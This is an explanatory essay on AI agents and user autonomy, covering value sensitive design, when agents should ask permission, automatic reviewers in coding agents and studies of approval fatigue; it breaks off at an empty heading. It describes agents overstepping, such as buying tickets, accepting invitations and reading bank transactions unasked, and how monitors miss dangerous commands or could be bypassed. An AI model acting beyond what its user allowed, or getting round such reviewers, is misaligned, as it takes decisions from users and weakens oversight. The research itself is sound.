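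As for knowledge, Rosa received a ticket without learning that a direct flight existed or that the agent had concluded from her past trips that she cared most about price. She also didn't know how it decided which messages were low priority. The workshop suggested that systems should display a history of what agents have done. A short record of the messages the agent used, the flights it rejected and the mail it set aside would have given her most of the information she needed, without an explanation of how the language model works.

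Finally, suppose the maker's website promised that the agent "checks your mail for conflicts". The agent checked once, just before it bought the ticket. Rosa naturally took the promise to mean that it would keep checking, and the maker could have prevented the misunderstanding with a few more words.

Asking Rosa to approve the purchase might not have helped much, because she could have approved the €120 flight without learning about the €190 one. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final say over an AI's output doesn't by itself give a person control over the action the AI carries out.

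Who should bear the loss depends on these facts as well as on the outcome. If the settings were easy to find and the record was clear, it is fair to expect Rosa to accept the loss. If she had told the agent to buy the cheapest ticket and not to worry about refunds, she is also responsible for the unusable ticket, even if she knows little about the software. But she still has a complaint about the message the agent filed away, unless she knew how it was sorting her mail. Her case is strongest if the website misled her.

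An agent can also produce a good outcome while undermining its user's autonomy. Suppose Rosa never asked for a flight. The agent found the invitation, bought an excellent ticket at a low price and told the organiser she was coming, while she was still wondering how to decline. It would score well on efficiency and reliability, but it would have made a decision that was hers to make.

### Objections

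One objection is that the framework looks only at a person and a machine, while autonomy depends on other people. Of the 161 papers that Bennett and colleagues reviewed, the largest group, 33, dealt with ageing and accessibility. In these papers autonomy often meant having the support to live independently and keep up ties with family and friends. Laitinen and Sahlgren go further and hold that respect from others is part of what makes a person autonomous. If Rosa sets up an agent for her elderly father and chooses all its settings, the agent might pass every test from her point of view while her father has no say.

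The organisers' concession that society may influence a person's goals doesn't help Rosa's father, because it is about where goals come from. A better reply is to apply the four tests to everyone whose affairs the agent handles. Her father should be able to stop the agent and see what it has done. Laitinen and Sahlgren would say he has a right to take part in decisions about his life, even if he can no longer manage everything alone. This answers much of the objection, although no setting will help him if his family treats him as incapable.

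Laitinen and Sahlgren note that systems which predict what people want from past behaviour can miss changes in what they want, and can miss what people wish they wanted. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Someone who has always taken the cheapest night flight may decide to stop arriving exhausted, while the agent keeps booking night flights. This could happen even if capability, complexity, knowledge and misrepresentation posed no problem when the person started using the agent. It therefore seems sensible to treat change over time as a separate aspect, and to ask whether users can easily tell an agent to disregard what it has inferred from their past. Autonomy doesn't require people to stick to their old choices, as Laitinen and Sahlgren say, so a recent explicit instruction should normally outweigh a habit. It is harder to say what an agent should do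 when the recent instruction comes from a craving the user wants to be rid of. The four conditions for interference are some help, but they require a judgement about harm that an agent may make badly.

An agent could also influence its user's goals. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI systems which constantly nudge people towards particular choices could shape their thinking without their noticing. Such a user might get things done very effectively and still not be self-governing. Laitinen and Sahlgren are less worried about recommendations as such. In their view, an open suggestion gives people an option, and influence becomes a problem when it is hidden. That seems right for a single suggestion about a flight, but it is less reassuring when an agent draws up every shortlist, as Maes's first personalised newspaper did with the day's stories.

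Finally, autonomy may be too vague to serve as a measure. Bennett and colleagues found that researchers used "autonomy" and "agency" for many things, often interchangeably, and that few papers defined them. This vagueness is a good reason not to give an agent a single autonomy score. It matters less for the workshop's list, because a designer can check whether an agent has an off switch, how long users take to find it and whether the advertising is accurate without first defining autonomy. Deciding which failures matter most still requires judging what is important in the user's life.

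## How can designers build respect for users' values into software?

Value sensitive design, the method that grew out of Batya Friedman's work in the 1990s, helps designers find out what matters to people while they can still change the product. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) defines a value as something a person or group considers important in life. It lists thirteen values that software often affects, including privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability and calmness, as prompts that designers can add to.

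The method assumes that a product's features make some values easier to realise and others harder. An office calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps colleagues hold one another to account, but makes it hard to keep a doctor's appointment private. The calendar affects privacy even if its designers never thought about it.

### Three kinds of investigation

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the software will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. For example, Friedman and two colleagues proposed that people trust others who could harm them but who they believe won't. Engineers had often called a system trustworthy if it performed as expected, but by this definition, a shopping site that never crashes may still not deserve its customers' trust.

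An empirical investigation studies people through interviews, surveys, experiments or measurements such as heart rate. It can show how people choose between conflicting values and whether they do what they say they do. A technical investigation studies the technology itself. For instance, some video systems that link offices blur the picture so colleagues can tell that someone is in without seeing what they are doing. A technical investigation can also involve building something new to support a value. Designers can do the three investigations in any order and return to one when another reveals a problem.

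Designers who follow this method also consider people other than users. Direct stakeholders use a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. Designers of computerised medical records often thought about doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers but gave too little attention to patients' privacy. If an agent reads Rosa's mail to plan her trip, the organiser who wrote to her about the meeting is an indirect stakeholder.

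One project shows how easily designers could miss people who are affected by a system without using it. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues covered an office window with a large screen showing a live view of the plaza outside. In early results, people looked at the screen as often as others looked out of the real window, although the real window did more to relieve mild stress when they gazed for at least 30 seconds. People crossing the plaza did not know they were on the screen. The researchers surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, whether one person or millions would be watching, which a study of the office workers alone would not have found.

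Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder in a system, so Friedman and colleagues suggest prioritizing people the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat.

### Cookies in the Mozilla browser

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores on a visitor's computer and reads again later. Cookies can track what is in a shopping basket or help an advertiser follow someone from site to site. According to figures from 2000 that Friedman and colleagues cite, 59% of the sites that collected identifying information did so without telling visitors or asking their permission, while 88% of users wanted sites to ask permission. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others chose cookies for an early trial of the method.

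They began with a conceptual investigation of informed consent, drawing on the Belmont Report, a set of American ethical guidelines for research on people. They arrived at five criteria:

- **Disclosure:** the person gets accurate information about the benefits and harms they might reasonably expect.
- **Comprehension:** the person interprets that information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the person's choice.
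- **Competence:** the person has the mental, emotional and physical abilities needed to consent.
- **Agreement:** the person has a reasonably clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw at any time.

The next step was a technical investigation of existing browsers. In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten (2001) traced how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed over five years, starting in 1995. Cookies had become more visible, and users had more options for accepting or declining them, but six "startling problems" remained. The 2006 account describes four that were still present in 1999. The browsers gave users some information about cookies but did not explain how a particular cookie might harm or benefit them. Internet Explorer users had to decline third-party cookies (those from a company other than the site being visited) one at a time.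 Neither browser told users when or why a site wanted to use a cookie it had already stored. A newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user, as it had in 1995.

The default setting matters most for deciding what users are responsible for. Someone who never opened their browser's settings had, in a sense, accepted thousands of cookies. But by the researchers' criteria they had not consented to any, because they had received no disclosure and no clear chance to decline. It would be unfair to say they had agreed to be tracked when the browser's makers had made that choice for them.

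The team then modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape Navigator. Whenever a site set a cookie, the browser added an entry to a sidebar, red for a third-party cookie and green for any other. Users could ignore the sidebar and keep reading, or click an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it on the spot.

The team also tested its designs on users during development. Early versions supported informed consent but were less usable, and the tests led the researchers to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. If a browser keeps asking about cookies that hardly matter, users may stop paying attention and accept or decline everything by rote, including the cookies that do matter. The guidelines for research on people had not suggested this criterion, perhaps because a volunteer in a medical trial signs a few forms, while someone browsing the web may encounter dozens of cookies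 in an hour.

The chapter gives no figures from these tests, so it is hard to know how many people noticed the sidebar or made better choices because of it. A browser can show users which company set a cookie, but not what the company will do with the information. Machine-readable privacy policies were meant to fill that gap.

### Are the values universal?

The team passed judgement on third-party cookies by colouring them red. Critics of value sensitive design have asked what entitles designers to make such judgements.

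Friedman and colleagues held that people everywhere share certain values but express them differently. Inuit living in an igloo have no separate rooms, for example, but they have conventions that protect some forms of privacy. The claim was psychological and covered only some values. Even so, Alan Borning, a co-author of the chapter, argued with Michael Muller in 2012 that the method's proponents should temper this claim and explain the context in which they drew up their lists of values. Friedman later took a softer position, writing in a book with David Hendry that the method "does not articulate a definitive answer" about universal values (quoted in Cociancig and Heuer, *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

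This concession does little to weaken the method. The Mozilla project needed only browser users, not everyone in the world, to value informed consent, and a poll suggested that most did. Even if privacy is a universal value, designers would still have to ask the people in the plaza whether an office screen should show them.

### Whose values count?

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that the method gives designers too little guidance on identifying stakeholders. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* describes a related worry that designers may hide their own voice and so claim moral authority they haven't earned.

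Cociancig and Heuer found some evidence for this in a review of 37 studies that applied the method to AI. For most values, researchers drew on existing literature or their own outlook more often than on the people concerned. Autonomy appeared in 17 of the studies and privacy in 15, but none dealt with universal usability, which means making technology usable by everyone. Surveys don't necessarily draw their values from participants either. Participants in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of the hidden instructions companies give their chatbots, rated a ready-made list of thirteen values.

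Borning's work on UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a region will grow under different policies, offers a partial answer. The team openly committed to fairness, accountability and democracy. Where residents disagreed about values, such as affordable housing or space for business, the team left them to weigh those values themselves and choose which results to look at. Residents' values also affected the engineering. Some cared about walkable neighbourhoods, and simulating walking needs a much finer map than simulating driving.

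The arrangement works well when each person can choose what to look at. It helps less with a default setting, because the designers have to choose one for everyone who never changes it.

### Does the method need an ethical theory?

Manders-Huits also argued that a survey can show what people value but not what they ought to value. Suppose most users had been happy with secret tracking. The method has no ethical theory to tell designers whether to go ahead, or how to justify giving up some privacy for convenience.

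Friedman and Hendry reply that moral discourse is "rife with disagreement" anyway, and that the lack of a fixed theory lets designers adapt the method. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes how Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted it for healthcare robots by adding an ethics of care, which evaluates a design by whether it supports attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. These four elements can conflict as well. A patient may refuse a lifting robot that would be safer than a tired nurse, and they don't settle whether to respect the refusal. *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?* (2026) tried a design method based on virtues. Most participants thought the resulting designs would improve language models, but they often pointed out trade-offs.

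The Mozilla project is less open to Manders-Huits's objection than a project that simply polls people and builds what they want. Its standard came from research ethics, where people had already argued for it at length, and the user tests only showed how to meet it without exhausting anyone. But choosing the standard still required a moral argument, which the method doesn't supply.

Designers can sometimes avoid a trade-off between values. Friedman and colleagues imagine an elderly person whose family watches over them by video. The person doesn't mind the family knowing that somebody is visiting, but wants to keep the visitor's identity private. A system that reported a visit without showing a face might satisfy everyone. When no such design exists, Friedman and colleagues recommend discussing the options with the stakeholders, though this doesn't guarantee agreement.

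### Agents built on language models

The method has only recently reached this kind of software. Only one of the 37 studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, all published by the end of 2024, mentioned generative AI. Twenty-one of the studies included all three kinds of investigation, but only one reported repeating any. That is a serious omission, because the Mozilla team discovered the need for minimal distraction by going back and forth between building and testing.

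Language models also make the technical work harder. As *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) points out, programmers can write a value into traditional software as a fixed rule, while a language model represents values as probabilities learned from data. Mozilla's programmers could make sure that every third-party cookie got a red entry, but nobody can be as sure that a model instructed to protect its user's privacy will do so every time. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which statements of users' values and preferences steered web agents' decisions, but whatever stood out on the page still had a strong influence. It therefore seems wise to put important limits, such as a maximum price, in ordinary code that the model can't override.

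The largest study of agents to use the method so far is *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It examines OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The researchers collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from late January to late April 2026 and narrowed them to 73,093 first-person accounts. They used a small language model, GPT-5 mini, to label each account with the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved and whether the user's experience supported the value. They dropped courtesy from Friedman's list of values and added nine others, including affordability and meaningful human control.

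Autonomy was the most common value, and about 85% of the posts that raised it described an agent that supported it. The figure was 55% across all values, but 35% for posts about what the agent's work cost and 29% for posts about the effort of supervising it. One user discovered that the agent had been running up charges 48 times a day to check whether anything was scheduled. Universal usability, which concerns who can use the agent at all, was also among the five most common values, and many of the posts about it concerned installation and setup. It was absent from the 37 earlier studies, which supports the critics who say that researchers overlook values when they start from their own lists.

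Users were content to set limits beforehand or check a record afterwards. They disliked answering questions while the agent was working, especially about steps they had already approved or in a window they couldn't see. One user who could watch each step in a tidy display called it "a huge sanity saver". Ma and colleagues conclude that the burden came from answering questions rather than from looking at the agent's work. The Mozilla sidebar had relied on much the same distinction.

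They recommend that agents come with a spending limit, narrow access that users can widen, approvals that stay in effect, and a way for users to define what counts as finished, all of which users can adjust without typing commands. They haven't built or tested such an agent. Their figures also need some caution. Six people found the labels on 400 posts at least 90% accurate, but they could see the model's answers while checking, and the team had used the same posts to write its definitions. Early adopters who post on Reddit may not resemble other users, and one person may have written many of the posts.

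Even so, the posts help show what users can fairly be held responsible for. One user complained that OpenClaw's default settings left its control panel open to anyone who found the computer's internet address, and listed four changes owners needed to make. A skilled user who ignored such a list would bear some responsibility for a break-in. Someone who had never heard of the list would be in much the same position as the person whose browser silently accepted every cookie in 1999.

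The study leaves out people affected by other people's agents, because the researchers kept only accounts by those who had used OpenClaw or tried to. They would have excluded someone whose private message an agent had read and passed on, just as Kahn and Friedman would have missed the people in the plaza if they had studied only the office.

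## When should an agent stop and ask?

OpenClaw's users disliked questions that interrupted its work, but most people would want an agent to check with them before deleting their photographs. Researchers were studying when an agent should ask long before language models could carry out tasks for people. Their basic answer is that it depends on how likely users are to want the action, how much harm a mistake would do and how much the question would bother them.

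### Two thresholds

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described agents that learned to sort email and manage a calendar by copying their users. When a meeting invitation arrived, the calendar agent found the most similar past invitations and predicted that the user would respond in the same way. It also calculated its confidence in the prediction, which was high if the past invitations were very similar to the new one and the user had responded to them all alike. Confidence was low if the user's past responses differed or there were few similar invitations.

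The user set two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. Above the lower "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action, which the user could accept or ignore. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent took the action and added it to a list the user could read later. Users could therefore require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse.

Confidence thresholds are only useful if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems with simulated users. The agents learned to predict mostly correctly, and they had high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected agents to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent. They also suggested showing users a chart of the agent's past right and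 wrong predictions to help them choose their thresholds. It is fairer to hold users responsible for a threshold they chose after seeing such a chart than for one they accepted without knowing how often the agent is wrong.

### Horvitz's rule

Maes and Kozierok let users set the thresholds. Eric Horvitz showed how to calculate them in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He and colleagues at Microsoft had built LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment for the user to check. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

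A simplified version shows how the rule works. Suppose a wanted action is worth 1 to the user, an unwanted one costs L, a question costs c, and doing nothing is worth 0. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Suppose too that the user reads every question and answers it correctly, so that after asking, the agent acts only if the action is wanted. The expected values are then:

- **Acting:** p − (1 − p)L
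- **Asking:** p − c
- **Doing nothing:** 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when p > c. Acting is better than asking when (1 − p)L < c, or equivalently when p > 1 − c/L. A question is worth asking when the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the nuisance it causes.

Suppose each task in the table is worth €10 to Rosa, whose agent bought her a ticket to Lisbon, and she would pay 50 cents to avoid the time and annoyance of answering a question. Then c is 0.05.

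| Action | Cost if unwanted | L | Act without asking if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming a file, with an undo button | €0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Buying a ticket she can cancel for €5 | €5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Buying a non-refundable €200 ticket | €200 | 20 | 0.9975 |
| Deleting the only copy of files that would cost €2,000 to recreate | €2,000 | 200 | 0.99975 |

The agent should never ask about renaming the file, because a question is as much trouble as the mistake. In the other rows it should ask whenever p is between 0.05 and the figure in the last column. The two purchases have very different thresholds, which suggests that "always ask before buying" is a sensible rule for the expensive ticket but too crude for some purchases. A threshold of 0.9975 allows at most one unwanted purchase in 400. Nobody could confirm that an agent's estimates were that accurate without watching it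 make thousands of purchases, so for high-stakes, irreversible actions it is simpler to ask every time. Horvitz allowed for such shortcuts, noting that designers or users could set the thresholds directly.

The probability must also apply to the exact action the agent would take. Rosa's agent could be almost certain that she wanted to be in Lisbon on the 12th but much less sure that she wanted a non-refundable ticket with a tight connection.

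The threshold for acting also changes from moment to moment. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is then worse, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because doing nothing is then worse. Horvitz's team found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer it when a message was long.

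When an agent should ask also depends on how much asking interrupts the user. *Autonomous Interface Agents* (Lieberman, 1997) described Letizia, an agent that showed web pages its user might like in a separate window while the user went on browsing. The user could ignore these suggestions, and Letizia would soon have another chance to suggest something better. Lieberman argued that this allowed an agent to be "bolder" than a search engine, which has to get its answer right the first time.

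Horvitz compared the value to the user of acting and not acting, so if an agent might cancel somebody else's booking, the designer has to add that person's loss to L, or the agent will ask too rarely. LookOut let its users change the values or the thresholds. If only the maker can set them, the maker decides which mistakes the user will get a chance to prevent.

People also may not read every question. A user who approves everything is interrupted without gaining any protection.

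### Undo and "doing less"

Rosa's agent could move the files to a bin instead of deleting them. If restoring them cost her only 50 cents, L would fall from 200 to 0.05 and there would be no reason to ask. For mistakes that are easy to reverse, an undo button protects users as well as a question does, and they need to use it only when something has gone wrong.

This works only if Rosa notices the mistake before the bin is emptied. If she does so 99 times out of 100, an unwanted deletion costs her about €20 on average, most of it from the one time she misses it. L is then about 2, and the agent should ask unless p is above roughly 0.98. Even a small chance of missing the mistake makes asking worthwhile again, so Erickson's warning that people may not notice what a program has done on its own is serious. An agent that relies on undo needs to report clearly what it did and leave enough time to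 reverse it. If it does neither, it is unfair to tell users they could have undone the damage.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. Horvitz recommended "doing less" when the user's wishes are uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most likely week and let the user choose. An agent could similarly save an email as a draft, or fill in a booking form and stop before paying. This completes most of the task without committing the user to anything. It also makes the agent's question easier to answer, because the user can see exactly what they are approving.

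### Five levels of autonomy

Thresholds apply to single actions, but designers also have to decide how much a user takes part in a whole task. Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with the same example, an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents and is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
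| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user does the research | Direct everything; the agent acts only when called on or approved |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on some of the tasks, such as reading reports | Edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
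| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or consent for an important step | Approve or refuse, and choose beforehand what needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report | Read the log and use an emergency off switch |

The model and its tools are the same at every level. The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters most for deciding what to ask. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user needs from the report. At level 4, it chooses a short document with bullet points and asks for confirmation, offering alternatives only if the user refuses. An approver can reject a bad proposal but, as with Rosa's flight, may never learn of a better one. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions, but they acknowledge two unsolved problems. Users may approve without thinking, and the agent may not recognise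 which actions are important enough to need approval.

A single level can be misleading for an agent that does many things. Rosa might want level 5 for filing newsletters and level 3 for travel, which Maes's separate thresholds would allow. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that makers renew the certificate when they add new tools. But a level may be a poor measure of risk. In their example, a level 4 agent that needs only a quick approval to start earning money by itself is about as risky as a level 5 agent that can do so unaided.

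### Coding and browser agents in late 2026

To decide when an agent should ask, makers of current agents rely mostly on lists of actions rather than calculated probabilities. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now has a Manual mode, which still asks before most such actions, and an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for individual subscribers and small teams in August 2026 and has since become the usual starting mode on all plans.

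In auto mode, Claude Code can read and edit most files in the project folder without any review. A second model checks most other actions. By default, it blocks the agent from releasing software to customers, making mass deletions from online storage, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, or sending sensitive data to outsiders. The agent may delete jobs that it started in the same session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

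These rules depend largely on L. For example, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes before running a command that could discard them. According to Anthropic, a user can also lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Saying "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared copy of the code) isn't enough unless the user also names the part to overwrite. Each permission normally covers one action.

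Users can also forbid actions. If someone types "don't push", the second model treats this as a reason to block any attempt to upload the code. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction, so Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for anyone who needs a guarantee. A user who gave a clear instruction and didn't know it could be lost has a good excuse if the agent later acts against it.

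OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for what it can do and when it must ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default and, on a user's own computer, can usually touch only the current project. The user can have it ask before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to go beyond these limits, or never. Questions go to the user unless they choose a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer's job includes refusing destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. The limits reduce the harm Codex can do, so it is reasonable for it to ask fewer questions when working within them.

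Such limits work less well for agents that use a web browser, because shopping and booking require connecting to other people's computers. When Claude Code controls the Chrome browser in auto mode, it may open an address the user has named, but the second model blocks actions that could send a page's contents or the user's login details to another site. This helps prevent leaks, but it wouldn't stop an agent from buying the wrong ticket on the right website. To prevent that, the user needs a spending limit or an agent that asks before paying.

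### Should some agents never be built?

The threshold in Horvitz's rule stays below 1 however large L becomes, so a sufficiently confident agent would always be allowed to act. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue for an absolute limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. Developers choose which functions a less autonomous agent can use, and can leave out any means of contacting strangers, for example. An agent that writes its own functions could find a way around this. Mistakes in one step also carry over into the next, and people tend to trust a system that is usually right even when it is wrong.

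Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is a good argument against trusting a machine's certainty when a mistake would be catastrophic. But someone who saw only the alarm and an "approve" button, with no other evidence to check, might have done no better than the computer.

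Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters of full autonomy argue it could help us understand human intelligence and make up for human error. Some expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as people, to be fully autonomous, and hope it would help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system. Feng and colleagues make a narrower case for level 5. They argue that users may make the result worse by intervening in a task too complex for them to follow, and that an agent in a sealed test environment can't harm anyone outside it.

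The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests. Feng and colleagues' level 5 still includes an emergency off switch, and Mitchell and colleagues fear an agent that could override one. Coding agents already write and run their own code, but within limits such as Codex's. Whether these agents are fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense depends on whether those limits hold, so engineers have to test them.

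Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy, although they find that assistance and efficiency can improve as autonomy increases. An agent with a working off switch can provide most of these benefits, and the switch has almost no drawback when nobody uses it. This is a strong argument against agents that people can't stop, but it doesn't follow that agents should ask permission often. If an agent guarding a company's server detects a break-in at three in the morning, waiting for someone to wake up and approve disconnecting the server could be disastrous, while disconnecting it is easy to reverse. The owner can keep control by deciding beforehand that the agent may disconnect the server but not erase it.

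## Do people read what they approve?

Horvitz's rule protects users only if they read what the agent asks. Researchers measured how often people read such messages long before agents ran on language models, first with web browser warnings and then with phone apps.

### Browser warnings and phone permissions

Browsers warn people about sites that may try to steal their details or infect their computer, and about sites whose identity the browser can't confirm. In a Carnegie Mellon University study, even in the best case, half the participants logged in to their bank accounts despite a warning that the site might not be their bank's. One of the researchers said people didn't understand the warning.

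In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt reported a more encouraging result from more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake sites, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. Better design also helped Chrome's insecure-connection warning, where the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62% after Google changed it to steer them towards the safe choice.

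Android's permission screens did much worse. At the time, anyone installing an Android app saw a list of what it would be able to do, such as read their contacts, and had to accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. In a separate survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app.

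Few people understood the list of permissions. Only 8 of 302 correctly answered all three questions about them. One permission, listed under the heading "Services that cost you money", let an app make phone calls. Almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls.

Three of the ten people who knew about the permission list but ignored it said they used to read it. Felt and colleagues suspected fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed such a list. One woman had worried about apps tracking her location until she noticed how many requested permission to do so. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequences. It probably explains part of the gap between phones and browsers. A browser warning is fairly rare and signals that something may be wrong, whereas a list that appears for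 nearly every app gives people little information about the one they are installing. Even so, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Coding agents show approval prompts far more often than phones did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who said the point of working faster was lost if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

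According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want the job done differently. Still, the difference suggests that people exercise judgement when they are asked about their own goals rather than a line of code.

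To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated on coding work, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one confirmation prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic reviewer that Claude Code uses in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

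The reviewer stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer had let through. Another 110 commands got past both. Requiring both to approve would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated confirmation prompts. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, though, because they approved about 83% of them even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the command, or cared little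 about a computer that wasn't theirs.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default, and the 13.6% is best treated as a rough figure. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each session had only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start.

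Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. A model did the grading, and users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so people who keep manual approval may differ from the others or do different kinds of work.

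### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users often stop approving each action but may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

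The first half of that interpretation is better supported than the second. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most such interruptions improve the work rather than prevent a disaster. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. Someone watching an agent send emails may notice a mistake only after the message has been sent.

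### Independent studies

Developers admit to many of the habits that Anthropic measured. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to mistake repeated approval for a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

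Developers who review an agent's code carefully seem only slightly less likely to approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. Knowing about such problems probably doesn't make people careless, and the survey can't establish the cause of the difference. But the difference remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents, so general warnings about risk are unlikely to solve the problem.

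These people all worked with software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. These included reading the user's bank transactions and publicly announcing that the user was away. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who had to approve everything still allowed 96 of 238 extra actions (40%).

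Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many would consider helpful. Excluding the phone call, the share falls to 32%. Other approvals are harder to explain. In one group, people approved 24 of 56 actions that they had told Yan beforehand the assistant should never take. People in this group had set their own rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", which left the decisions for later. They blocked the fewest unrequested actions, yet felt as much in control as everyone else.

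### What the prompt shows

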